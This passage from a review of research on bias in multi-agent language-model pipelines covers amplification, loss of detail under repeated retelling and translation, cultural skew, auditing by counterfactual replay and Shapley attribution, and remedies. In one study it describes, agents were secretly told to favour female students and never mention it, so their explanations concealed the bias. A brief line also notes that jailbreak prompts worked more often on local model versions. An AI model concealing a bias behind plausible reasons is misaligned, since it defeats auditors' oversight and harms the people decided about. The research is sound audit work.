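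| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Fourth ÷ first (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

For GPT-4o, the gap between the top and bottom candidates grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points. Gemini-1.5-pro's score fell, although Li and colleagues describe the growth as consistent. In four of the seven models whose scores rose, more than 60% of the rise had happened by the second agent, so even a short chain would show most of the effect.

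Bias still grew when the agents had different jobs, but the pattern changed. When the third agent re-examined the earlier judgments, the score fell at that step in six of the eight models. It then rose in all eight when a fourth agent summarised the discussion. In a network where several agents answered side by side, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.16 as a lawyer and 0.36 as a doctor, so a step's instructions can matter as much as its position in the chain.

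More connections and more rounds generally increased the scores. With each of four models, four passes through a network of linked agents produced final scores 1.6 to 2.6 times the first agent's. With the two DeepSeek models, scores also rose more when agents saw all the earlier reasons than when they saw only the preceding agent's.

### Growing confidence is not the same as unfairness

These scores show that agents became more confident, but agents can become more confident without favoring any group. For example, a model might assess three scenarios, each involving a woman, a man and a non-binary person. It gives 0.6 to the woman in the first, the man in the second and the non-binary person in the third, and 0.2 to everyone else, so each group averages one-third. If later agents raise every 0.6 to 0.7 and split the rest evenly, the Gini coefficient rises but each group still averages one-third.

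An even split isn't always the fair answer, either. In the transplant scenario, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the models favoured the youngest because he would probably benefit for longest. People disagree about whether that is discrimination or sound medicine, but the score counts it as bias. In another scenario, a website was deciding whether to suspend a user for a borderline post. The prompt asked which user to "prioritize", and DeepSeek-R1 increasingly chose a 100-year-old Hispanic woman. It is unclear whether prioritizing her would mean protecting her account or suspending it.

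The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from that instruction, and a system without it might behave differently. Li and colleagues found that the last agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people, but without the first agent's choices for comparison, this doesn't show that the preference grew.

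In the paper's most striking example, a document increased the bias more than the chain of agents did. The researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario saying that young people often produce innovations. Without it, a Gemini model gave the youngest applicant 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. With it, the first agent gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the later agents gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sentence therefore widened the gap between top and bottom from 0.1 to 0.5, while the chain widened it only from 0.5 to 0.6. In a system that retrieves documents, the choice of documents could matter more than the number of steps that follow.

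Even so, the growth in confidence is a defect, because the later agents were copies of the same model and had no new facts about the candidates. Their agreement was not independent evidence, though an official who saw four agents agree might reasonably think it was. But most of the models date from 2024, and current ones may be less easily swayed.

### When researchers measure gaps between groups

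Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, measured unfairness between groups directly. They had models predict people's incomes or loan defaults from real records and compared the results for men and women. Each multi-agent system consisted of three different models, which discussed each case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. The study used ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

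The typical change was a small improvement. Compared with one of its member models working alone, the median system had a 3% smaller gap in accuracy between men and women on the income task and an 8% smaller gap on the loan task. One measure, the gap in precision (how often a "yes" prediction was right), got worse on both tasks, rising by a median of 6% on the income task and 10% on the loan task.

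Some increases are much larger than the averages, with gaps in extreme cases growing about tenfold. A gap that starts near zero can grow tenfold and still be small, but the variation is a good reason not to assume that a system is fair because its parts are.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. In one system, the gap in accuracy between men and women on the income test was 0.108 to 0.115 for the three models alone and 0.133 for the models together. Madigan and colleagues present the increase as bias that emerged from the interaction. But the test covered 488 people, and if half were women, four or five more mistakes about one sex would account for the rise from 0.115 to 0.133.

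Bias grows more reliably when researchers introduce it deliberately. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) mixed neutral Llama 3.2 agents with others whose biased opinions never changed. The neutral agents' opinions moved towards the biased ones faster than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicts. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told agents to favour female students when predicting exam results. In one system, the combined effect on Gemini 3 was nearly twice the sum of the separate effects, while GPT-5.4 was affected much less. These experiments show how a bias could spread after it enters a system, but ordinary developers don't instruct their agents to discriminate.

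### Cooperation, debate and competition

The way agents talk to each other also affects the result. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The correct answer was that the text didn't say. The agents cooperated, debated or competed over up to four turns, and the researchers counted a conversation as a success if no agent gave a stereotyped answer at the end.

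In the hardest version, the agents represented the two social groups contrasted in the question. On the BBQ benchmark, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent succeeded 86% of the time. Four agents succeeded 84% of the time when they cooperated, 78% when they debated and 27% when they competed. Across all models, benchmarks and group settings, four agents did worse than one in 79 of 81 comparisons.

That count makes communication look worse than it is, because four agents have four chances to fail. If each gave a neutral answer 86.4% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would do so in about 56% of conversations (0.864⁴). If they always failed on the same questions, the figure would be 86.4%. The results for cooperation and debate lie between these two figures, so they don't prove that talking made the agents more biased, but the result for competition is far below both.

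The study measured growth separately, by dividing the number of agents with stereotyped answers at a given turn by the number at the start. For a small GPT model, this ratio exceeded 2 under cooperation and debate, while competition slightly reduced the number of stereotyped answers. Cooperation and debate therefore limited how many conversations ended with stereotyped answers, but not how much bias grew once it had appeared. For example, a rise from 5 stereotyped answers to 10 gives a ratio of 2, while a fall from 60 to 55 gives 0.92 but leaves many more stereotyped answers. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, and its bias more than tripled under competition.

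An office would rarely tell its agents to represent rival social groups. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the group identities, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on BBQ was 93% when it worked alone, 93% when agents cooperated or debated, and 87% when they competed. Limiting contact between agents also helped. Five agents in a simple chain did better than five that all saw each other's answers, by 5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 13 points with Llama-3.1-70B. As in the chains Li and colleagues tested, bias spread mostly early, in the first round of communication.

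A chain can also reduce bias when one step checks for it. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) used 15 sentences, each written in both Standard American and African American English, and asked models to guess things about the writer. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of the 15 African American English versions and 8 of the standard ones. The researchers then had one agent write an answer, a second criticise it and a third revise it.

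Another model scored all the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The chain reduced the difference between the dialects' scores from 2.03 points to 0.38 for Claude, from 1.19 to 0.51 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.25 to −0.04 for Phi-4 Mini. With 120 answers per dialect (eight tasks for each sentence), only Claude's improvement is clearly larger than chance would produce. The scoring model judged only the text, so it could have missed bias that the reviser had reworded.

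### Repeated retelling and translation

Many pipelines pass on information rather than opinions. To study this, researchers borrowed the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) took its design from research on cultural evolution, where "cultural" refers to anything people pass on. A study of "cultural attractors" may therefore have nothing to do with national or religious cultures. According to a later paper, the 2024 study tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

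In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3 Flash received the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the original 26 details were left at the end, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always remained, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly.

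The speed of loss matters more than the final total, because few real pipelines have 100 steps. If a type of detail has a half-life of h steps, the share left after n steps is roughly:

share left = 0.5^(n/h)

Expressions of doubt had a half-life of one step, so about 12.5% would be left after three steps. Dates and vote counts had half-lives of at least seven steps, so at least about 74% would be left after three. In an asylum claim, "I think it was spring" could easily become a definite statement that a later document contradicts.

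Minority views may be similarly fragile. When a text described three views on data privacy, an average of 0.91 views remained after 100 steps. When four political arguments competed in one text, those that people usually find persuasive survived better than weaker ones, while arguments for and against a policy survived about equally. A model might also treat an argument that rests on an unfamiliar custom as weak and drop it, but Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test that.

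Readers found the retold texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts in them less well. Someone who reads the final version is therefore unlikely to notice what is missing.

Repeated translation shows more directly that a chain of model steps can distort text more in some languages than in others. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. News articles lost facts about five times as fast through Thai as through French. After 100 rounds through Thai, one text about a lorry driver who had to pay a fine had become a text about a small car that received compensation.

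If each step loses more facts from some files than from others, the gap can grow even if no step is worse than the one before. Suppose each step keeps 98% of the facts from French files and 90% of those from Thai files. After three steps, the French files retain 94% and the Thai files 73%, a difference of 21 points. An auditor who tested each step separately would find a gap of 8 points every time and could miss the total. These figures are invented, and larger current models probably lose far less.

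### How little of this research concerns culture

Most multi-step experiments measured confidence, gender gaps, stereotypes or lost facts. Most studies of cultural detail tested only a single step. *Which India Survives Translation?* is a single-step study that compared 54 model-written stories with Rajasthani, Tamil and Bengali literature. It found that the stories resembled each other more than such different traditions would suggest. Prompting in the regional language made the stories less similar to the literature, but the study used English translations of the literature, so part of that drop may come from comparing texts in different languages.

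The most direct measurement of lost cultural detail comes from Navneet, Chandra and Zhang's *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026). They collected emails, posts and articles with expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, such as "kindly do the needful". Five small models then rewrote the texts to sound "more professional". The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary, while the meaning stayed fairly close to the original.

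Across all types of marker, the loss was 53.1%. The paper's headline figure is only 10.26%, apparently because it averages over texts, many of which contained no markers. The 1,490 texts contained 624 markers in total, so at least 866 texts had none. The headline figure also includes results from gentler instructions, one of which told the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice.

The models did remove markers, but this does not by itself prove a tilt towards American English. The list of markers had no American expressions, so Navneet and colleagues could not check whether the models would remove those just as often. A second rewrite might remove most of the remaining markers or hardly any. The news story in the telephone experiment lost most of its details early and then stabilised, which suggests that later rewrites would remove fewer markers than the first.

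One study of culture did use several steps, and it found an improvement. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked pairs of small models whether the behaviour in a story fitted the etiquette of one of 75 countries. The models exchanged comments, and a larger model settled any disagreement. Debate was more accurate than the models alone in 20 of 21 pairings. It also reduced the differences in accuracy between cultural groups, measured relative to the best-served group.

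The larger model explains some of that success. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 scored 63.7% and 68.9% alone and 79.7% after debate, but the larger model scored 79.2% without any debate. The prompt also stated the relevant rule of etiquette, so the models had to apply the rule but didn't need to know it already. In a real pipeline, an earlier step might have left that rule out. No known study has measured cultural skew after each step of such a pipeline, from translation and search to summary and ranking.

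## How auditors find the step that causes the bias

When a pipeline treats some cultures worse than others, the final output rarely shows which step to fix. A low ranking could come from the ranking step, from a summary that dropped an important fact, or from an earlier translation that made that fact unclear. Testing each step separately can miss the problem. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, showed that two steps that are each fair can produce any degree of unfairness when combined, because the later step compares only the people whom the earlier one let through.

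Auditors can use counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the pipeline from a saved point with one thing changed. Researchers have developed it mainly to find out why software agents fail at tasks. Most of the evidence on it concerns failed tasks, race or gender, and its use for cultural bias is still largely a proposal.

### Replaying the pipeline

An audit of this kind goes as follows.

1. Save what every step received and what it produced.
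2. Run counterfactual pairs through the whole pipeline and measure the gap between their final results.
3. Compare the saved outputs of each pair and find the first step where they differ in more than wording.
4. Replace that step's output, for both files, with a reference version that a qualified person has written or approved.
5. Keep the earlier outputs as they were, rerun the later steps and measure the gap again.
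6. Repeat every run, including runs with the original output put back, to separate bias from random variation. Then test the other steps, alone and in combination.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses the same replace-and-rerun method to repair failed agents. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) describes an older version for conventional machine learning that removes one stage of data preparation and compares the predictions with and without it. Removing a stage is simpler than replacing it, but it doesn't work when the stage is necessary, such as translating a letter that an office's staff can't read.

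The last step makes the decision, but the bias may come from an earlier one. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had teams of five agents assess 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. With all five models and all four ways of arranging the team, Black patients received slightly more urgent triage on average than otherwise identical white patients. The largest gap was 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale. Neither telling the last agent to be fair nor deleting every demographic word from its input changed the gap, because the earlier agents' triage levels and test orders already differed by race. Each record looked defensible by itself, so the researchers could see the gap only by comparing complete runs for the same patient.

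The first difference between two files is also only a clue to which step causes the bias. In the same project, a gap between male and female patients could appear while the agents deliberated and disappear before they decided. A later step can also add a larger difference, so the auditor has to rerun the pipeline to learn whether the first one affected the decision.

### An invented example

Suppose a housing office receives letters in Somali. One model translates each letter into English, a second summarises it, and a third ranks the applications and recommends some of them for help. An auditor writes 400 pairs of letters that differ only in whether the applicant lost her home the week after Eid or the week after New Year. This detail should not affect the result, but the pipeline recommends the Eid letters 12 percentage points less often. The figures are invented.

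The first difference appears in the translation, which turns Eid into "a holiday". The summariser tends to leave out vague dates, and the ranking model ranks applicants lower if their accounts seem incomplete. The auditor asks a translator and a caseworker for reference versions and reruns the later steps with these.

| Steps corrected | Remaining gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | – |
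| Translation | 7 points | 5 points |
| Summary | 4 points | 8 points |
| Translation and summary | 2 points | 10 points |

The caseworker has to write each reference summary from the same translation that the model received. If she worked from the Somali letter, she would correct the translation as well, and the auditor could not separate the effect of the translation from the effect of the summary.

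One correction alone removes 5 points and the other removes 8, but together they remove only 10. For some letters, either correction is enough, because the summariser will keep a date that is translated exactly, and a careful summary keeps even a vague date. Adding the separate reductions gives 13 because it counts these letters twice.

The Shapley method divides the 10 points between the two steps by averaging how much each correction removes across both possible orders. If the auditor corrects the translation first, that removes 5 points, and correcting the summary then removes the other 5. If she corrects the summary first, that removes 8 points, and correcting the translation then removes the other 2.

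Translation: (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points

Summary: (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5 points

*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that averaging is used because each order produces a different division. The last 2 points remain after both corrections, so the auditor provisionally attributes them to the ranking model. A full analysis would treat the ranking as a third step to correct and test all eight combinations of corrections, which could change every share.

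Auditors also can't use a step's share to predict how much fixing that step would reduce the gap. Translation's share is 3.5 points, but fixing translation alone would remove 5 points, and fixing it once the summary has been fixed would remove only 2. An office that can make only one repair should fix the summary, because that leaves the smaller gap.

Steps can also hide each other's effects. If the translation and the summary would each delete the date, correcting only one would not restore it, and an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

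In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested the Shapley method on a simulated three-step run in which failure required mistakes at two of the steps. Together the two mistakes raised the probability of failure by 0.91, so the method should have attributed 0.455 to each. It attributed 0.44 and 0.45 to them, and about zero to the third step. The test is useful because the right answer was known, but the simulation is much simpler than a real case file.

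### Separating bias from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same file, so a changed result after one replacement is weak evidence that the replaced step mattered. Shah points out that rerunning from an early step also reruns all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because a later, decisive step came out differently.

Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo control in *ReplayRCA*. They replace one action of a failed agent and let the agent continue five times. As the placebo, they put the original action back and let the agent continue another five times.

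effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In the housing example, the auditor should likewise compare the gap under the reference translation with the gap in new runs that use the original translation. If she compares it with the 12 points she first measured, she could mistake a chance drop in the gap for an effect of the reference translation.

The amount of random variation differs widely between models. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran 16 invented medical cases through an unchanged sequence of model steps. With their main model, decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Variation in earlier steps also carried over into later ones, so to measure how unstable one step is, an auditor must fix its input and run it several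 times.

Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor. If a cultural detail has no effect, the two versions of a file should disagree about as often as identical runs do. But a flip rate near the floor is not evidence of fairness. For a yes-or-no decision with one run per version,

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the difference in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a pipeline recommends one version 50% of the time and the other 60%. Identical runs of the first version disagree 50% of the time and identical runs of the second disagree 48% of the time, an average of 49%. The two versions disagree with each other 50% of the time. A disadvantage of 10 points has raised the flip rate by only one.

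The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose the Eid letter did worse in 64 of the 400 pairs and better in 16, which gives the original gap of 12 points. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split. After both corrections, the Eid letter might do worse in 34 pairs and better in 26. That leaves a gap of 2 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The auditor would have no good evidence of bias in the ranking model, and would need at least 1,500 pairs to detect a gap that small.

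Comparing more than two groups requires another correction. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of six groups tends to be larger than the gap between two groups, because six groups give more chances for an extreme result. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculate that random variation alone makes the spread of six groups 2.25 times as large as the difference between two runs. In an earlier draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial bias.

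An audit can also create the difference it reports. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but the groups had different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the analysis accounted for that. An auditor who tests a correction should therefore use the same pairs of files before and after it. The order of candidates also matters, since being listed first gave an advantage about as large as any demographic effect in the study.

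### What the logs must contain

Asking a model to read the log of a run and name the step that went wrong takes less computation than rerunning it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways of doing this, in which the model read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half it thought contained the mistake. According to Shah, the best method named the correct step only about 14% of the time. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step, so its method relies on reruns.

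A high score can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, on one set of failures from a retail task, always naming the last step as the cause was right 96% of the time. That rule beat every trained method in the comparison, but only because the labelled mistake was usually at the end. It would miss any bias that begins in an earlier step, such as translation.

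Incomplete logs make attribution harder still. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search the full records identified the right step 30% of the time, but only 17% without each step's input and the description of the system. When it had the full records and could also rerun parts of the system, it reached 33%, which still left most of the failing steps unidentified. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

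Chen and colleagues recorded the following for each run:

- the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the code that connects them
- the order of the steps and the component that carried out each one
- everything each step received, including documents and messages from other steps
- everything it produced, with the results of any searches or other tools

An audit for cultural bias also needs the exact version and settings of each model and copies of any web pages the system used, since the models and pages may change before the audit. For example, without the pages that a news assistant retrieved, an auditor could not tell a failed search from a misread article. Offices that handle asylum claims or medical records would have to protect these logs carefully, because the logs contain everything in the original file, often in several versions.

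### Planting a known bias

An audit that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. To check, an auditor can plant a bias of known size and see whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. Their audit measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

In their experiment on exam results, Wu and colleagues planted biases at chosen steps to measure how much each one shifted the final result. One agent described patterns in the data, a second predicted which students would fail, and a third acted as judge when those predictions disagreed with a conventional statistical program. The planted instruction favoured female or male students in borderline cases, and the researchers measured its effect with a score they call Favor Bias Strength:

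FBS = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂)

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the planted bias and r is the rate with it. Group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. If the instruction lowers predicted failures among female students from 30% to 22% and raises them among male students from 35% to 38%, FBS is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. The score leaves out any gap that existed before the instruction, so a score of zero does not mean the system is fair.

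Wu and colleagues conclude that agents with the same bias can shift the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. The table lets readers check this for mathematics grades in the three-agent system, with the instruction to favour female students.

| Model | Sum of the three separate scores | Score with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
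| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only Gemini clearly exceeds its sum. GPT-5.4's difference is within the margin of error, and the other three models fall below their sums. In a simpler system with two agents, even Gemini scored only 0.497 when both were biased, below its sum of 0.704. On grades in Portuguese, its three-agent score was 0.140 against a sum of 0.113, a difference too small to be conclusive. The general claim therefore depends mostly on one model and one set of grades, and the system made predictions for only about 79 of the 395 mathematics students.

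Gemini's result has a plausible explanation. The judge decides only when the second agent and the statistical program disagree, so biasing the judge alone had almost no effect (0.008). When the other agents are biased too, there are more disagreements and the biased judge decides more cases. An auditor who tested the judge alone would have underestimated its contribution to the bias.

These experiments concern gender and school grades, and a bias planted by instruction may not spread in the same way as a cultural bias learned in training. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports that agents built on one model influenced each other's preferences for certain ways of reasoning. The influence was stronger when all the agents had neutral instructions than when they were told to prefer different things, apparently because copies of a model share the same tendencies. An audit that can find a bias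 planted at one step may therefore miss a bias common to every step.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis describes precisely what a step contributes by separating the part of an effect that passes through that step from the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease. The drug's direct effect is the change it would cause if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is the change if they did not take the drug but took the extra aspirin anyway.

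The same can be done with a ranking model that receives an applicant's name and a summary of the case. Suppose the pipeline writes a different summary when the name changes from A to B. The auditor can combine each name with each summary (the figures are again invented):

| | Summary written for A | Summary written for B |
|---|---|---|
| Name A | 60% recommended | 54% recommended |
| Name B | 58% recommended | 50% recommended |

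The total effect of the name is 50 − 60 = −10 points. The direct effect on the ranking model is 58 − 60 = −2 points, and the indirect effect through the summary is 54 − 60 = −6 points. The remaining −2 points arise only when name B and its summary appear together. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in a linear system, where one influence never changes the strength of another.

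These effects are easier to measure in an audit than in medicine, because auditors can run the same file through a pipeline under every combination, while doctors can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it under the same conditions.

Past records are a poor substitute for such reruns because they can hide bias. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes a hypothetical employer who hires 6% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5% of those without. The rates are similar because the employer favours men, and nearly all the men have convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the same employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

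### Which paths are unfair

A path from culture to a decision can be fair. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along paths that should not influence the decision, and argue that which paths these are depends on the setting. A fitness test that more men than women pass may be a fair way to choose construction workers, but not accountants.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018) turn this into a test for individual decisions in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex or race been different only along the unfair causal paths. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They regard this effect of gender as fair because it came through the choice of department. Others might disagree, for instance if some departments had discouraged women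 from applying.

In the Ramadan example, religion can legitimately affect the timing of tablets through fasting, but it should not affect an unrelated diagnosis. The auditor should decide which paths are fair before seeing the results, as with the choice between an invariance test and an adaptation test.

### When the cause remains uncertain

Every replacement depends on the choice of a reference, and qualified people may disagree about that choice. In the housing example, if a second translator's version left a gap of 9 points instead of 7, and nothing else changed, translation's share would fall from 3.5 points to 2.5. Auditors should use several references and report the range of results, especially when a phrase has no exact equivalent in the other language.

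Experts may also disagree about which step is to blame. When the experts who worked with Chen and colleagues first labelled the failed runs independently, their agreement on the faulty step was only moderate to substantial (0.64, where 1 is perfect). Their rule was to blame the point at which failure became inevitable, so a checking step that should have caught an earlier mistake is responsible for the failure. Under that rule, a caseworker who approves a bad translation could count as the cause, even though the bias began with the model. Auditors should therefore state whether they looked for the origin of the bias or for the last chance to correct it.

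When a system has many steps, auditors can't practically test every combination of corrected and uncorrected outputs. Three steps have eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, and each combination needs repeated runs on hundreds of files. Shah's method instead tests a random sample of the orders in which the steps can be corrected. This saves money but makes the estimate of each step's share of the bias less certain.

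An office may not be able to see or replace the steps inside a commercial product, and the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the original decision. Even the same version may not reproduce its decisions exactly. Bellibatlu and colleagues set one hosted model's randomness to zero, but its decisions still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons between identical runs. Shah recommends measuring how often a replay reproduces the original actions. The replay should run on a copy of the system so that it does not send letters to real applicants.

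Outsiders can still learn something about a closed model by changing its input. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varies how biased the retrieved documents are at each position in the search results, then estimates how strongly each position affects the bias of the answer. This requires control over the documents but no access to the model's internals. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) traced gender bias to components inside language models, including individual neurons. This finer analysis requires access to those components, which the providers of most commercial models keep hidden.

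A model's own explanation cannot fill these gaps. Wu and colleagues planted an instruction that told agents to favour one group and never to mention it. An agent that obeyed would have explained its predictions by the students' earlier grades and absences, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

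## What reduces cultural bias, and what each remedy costs

Once an auditor has found the step that causes a bias, an office can retrain the model, change its instructions, give it different documents, have a second model review its drafts, or check its decisions with an ordinary program. A remedy can help the system ignore cultural cues that are irrelevant to the task or adapt to those that matter. Most studies of remedies measure only adaptation, and some remedies that improve adaptation also increase the influence of irrelevant cues.

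### Local training data and local models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, further trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, largely on text in Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) compares the resulting models with the originals on a regional benchmark. The larger model's average score on cultural questions in seven languages rose from 35 to 56 out of 100, with gains in every language. The smaller model improved in four languages, got worse in Tamil and Thai, and stayed at zero in Burmese.

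The extra training caused these changes, but local text may not be the only reason. A much bigger NVIDIA model also guided the models' answers during post-training. The Filipino score of the larger of the two trained models rose from 53 to 72, although Filipino text appeared only in post-training.

Training the larger model took roughly 8,700 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $26,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. A government can afford this but may have to repeat the training whenever a better base model appears.

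Local versions of a model don't always know more about local culture. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, all now old, on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. A Thai version of Llama 3 scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, compared with 47.1% for the original Llama 3 and 72.7% for GPT-4o. A Nordic version scored one point lower than the original on Norwegian questions. Prompts designed to get round safety training worked two to three times as often on these local versions as on the original.

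The language of a test also affects its results. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that translating questions about local culture into English generally helped models, except in a few languages such as Chinese and French. But models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France tended to gain more from their home language than other models did, so a test in English could underrate them.

Developers can also train a model directly on survey answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with answers from 12 countries, then had the model predict individuals' answers to new questions. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. Ziaei also measured how much of the variety in people's opinions the predictions kept:

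σᵣ = σ(model) / σ(people)

σᵣ compares the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of people's answers, and a value of 1 means that the two vary equally. Training lowered σᵣ from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria it was 0.11 after training, which means the model gave Nigerians with very different views almost the same answer. Stereotyping of this kind can raise accuracy scores. Always giving the most common answer in each country would remove all variety within countries, yet it would score 63.2%, higher than any model in the study.

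*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training a model on survey data alone can make cultures look alike in its outputs and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding stories about everyday situations to the training data made the outputs for different cultures more distinct.

### Naming a culture in the instructions

Cultural prompting means telling the model whose culture to answer for, with a line such as "You are a citizen of Japan". It costs almost nothing. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tried it on four GPT and two DeepSeek models, using a 24-question survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences:

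D = Σ|mᵢ − cᵢ|

where mᵢ is the model's score on dimension i and cᵢ is the country's.

In English, telling the models to answer for China reduced their combined distance from China by 30%. In Chinese, the same instruction reduced it by only 7.5%, partly because changing the language had already brought the models 15% closer. The English prompts that named China gave the closest match of all. Even so, both DeepSeek models remained closer to the United States than to China in every condition, although a Chinese company built them. (*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, which used debate statements instead of a survey, generally found no significant effect of prompt language.)

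Luther and Brown's second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), covered eight models and six countries. Seven models moved closer to the countries named in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the total distance fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. The paper gives 31%, apparently because it divides the decrease by the lower number. Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries.

The results also varied by country. When the prompt named India, the models' combined distance from India fell by 22%, but when it named France, they moved 14% further from France and closer to the United States. All eight ended up nearer to the United States than to France. They may have been answering as if for a generic Western democracy. An office that uses cultural prompting should therefore test the prompts for each country it serves.

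Neither study checked whether the instruction also changes answers that should stay the same. That is a risk in medicine, where cultural details irrelevant to the diagnosis lowered accuracy on exam questions.

### How naming a culture produces stereotypes

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that adding "I live in" and a country's name to a prompt improved models' answers to cultural questions. A model can contain a local fact but fail to use it until the prompt names the place. For example, GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

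Naming the country in the prompt also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. The researchers gave five models 24 story prompts, with and without the country, and generated 30 stories from each. The average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for one Gemma 2 model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

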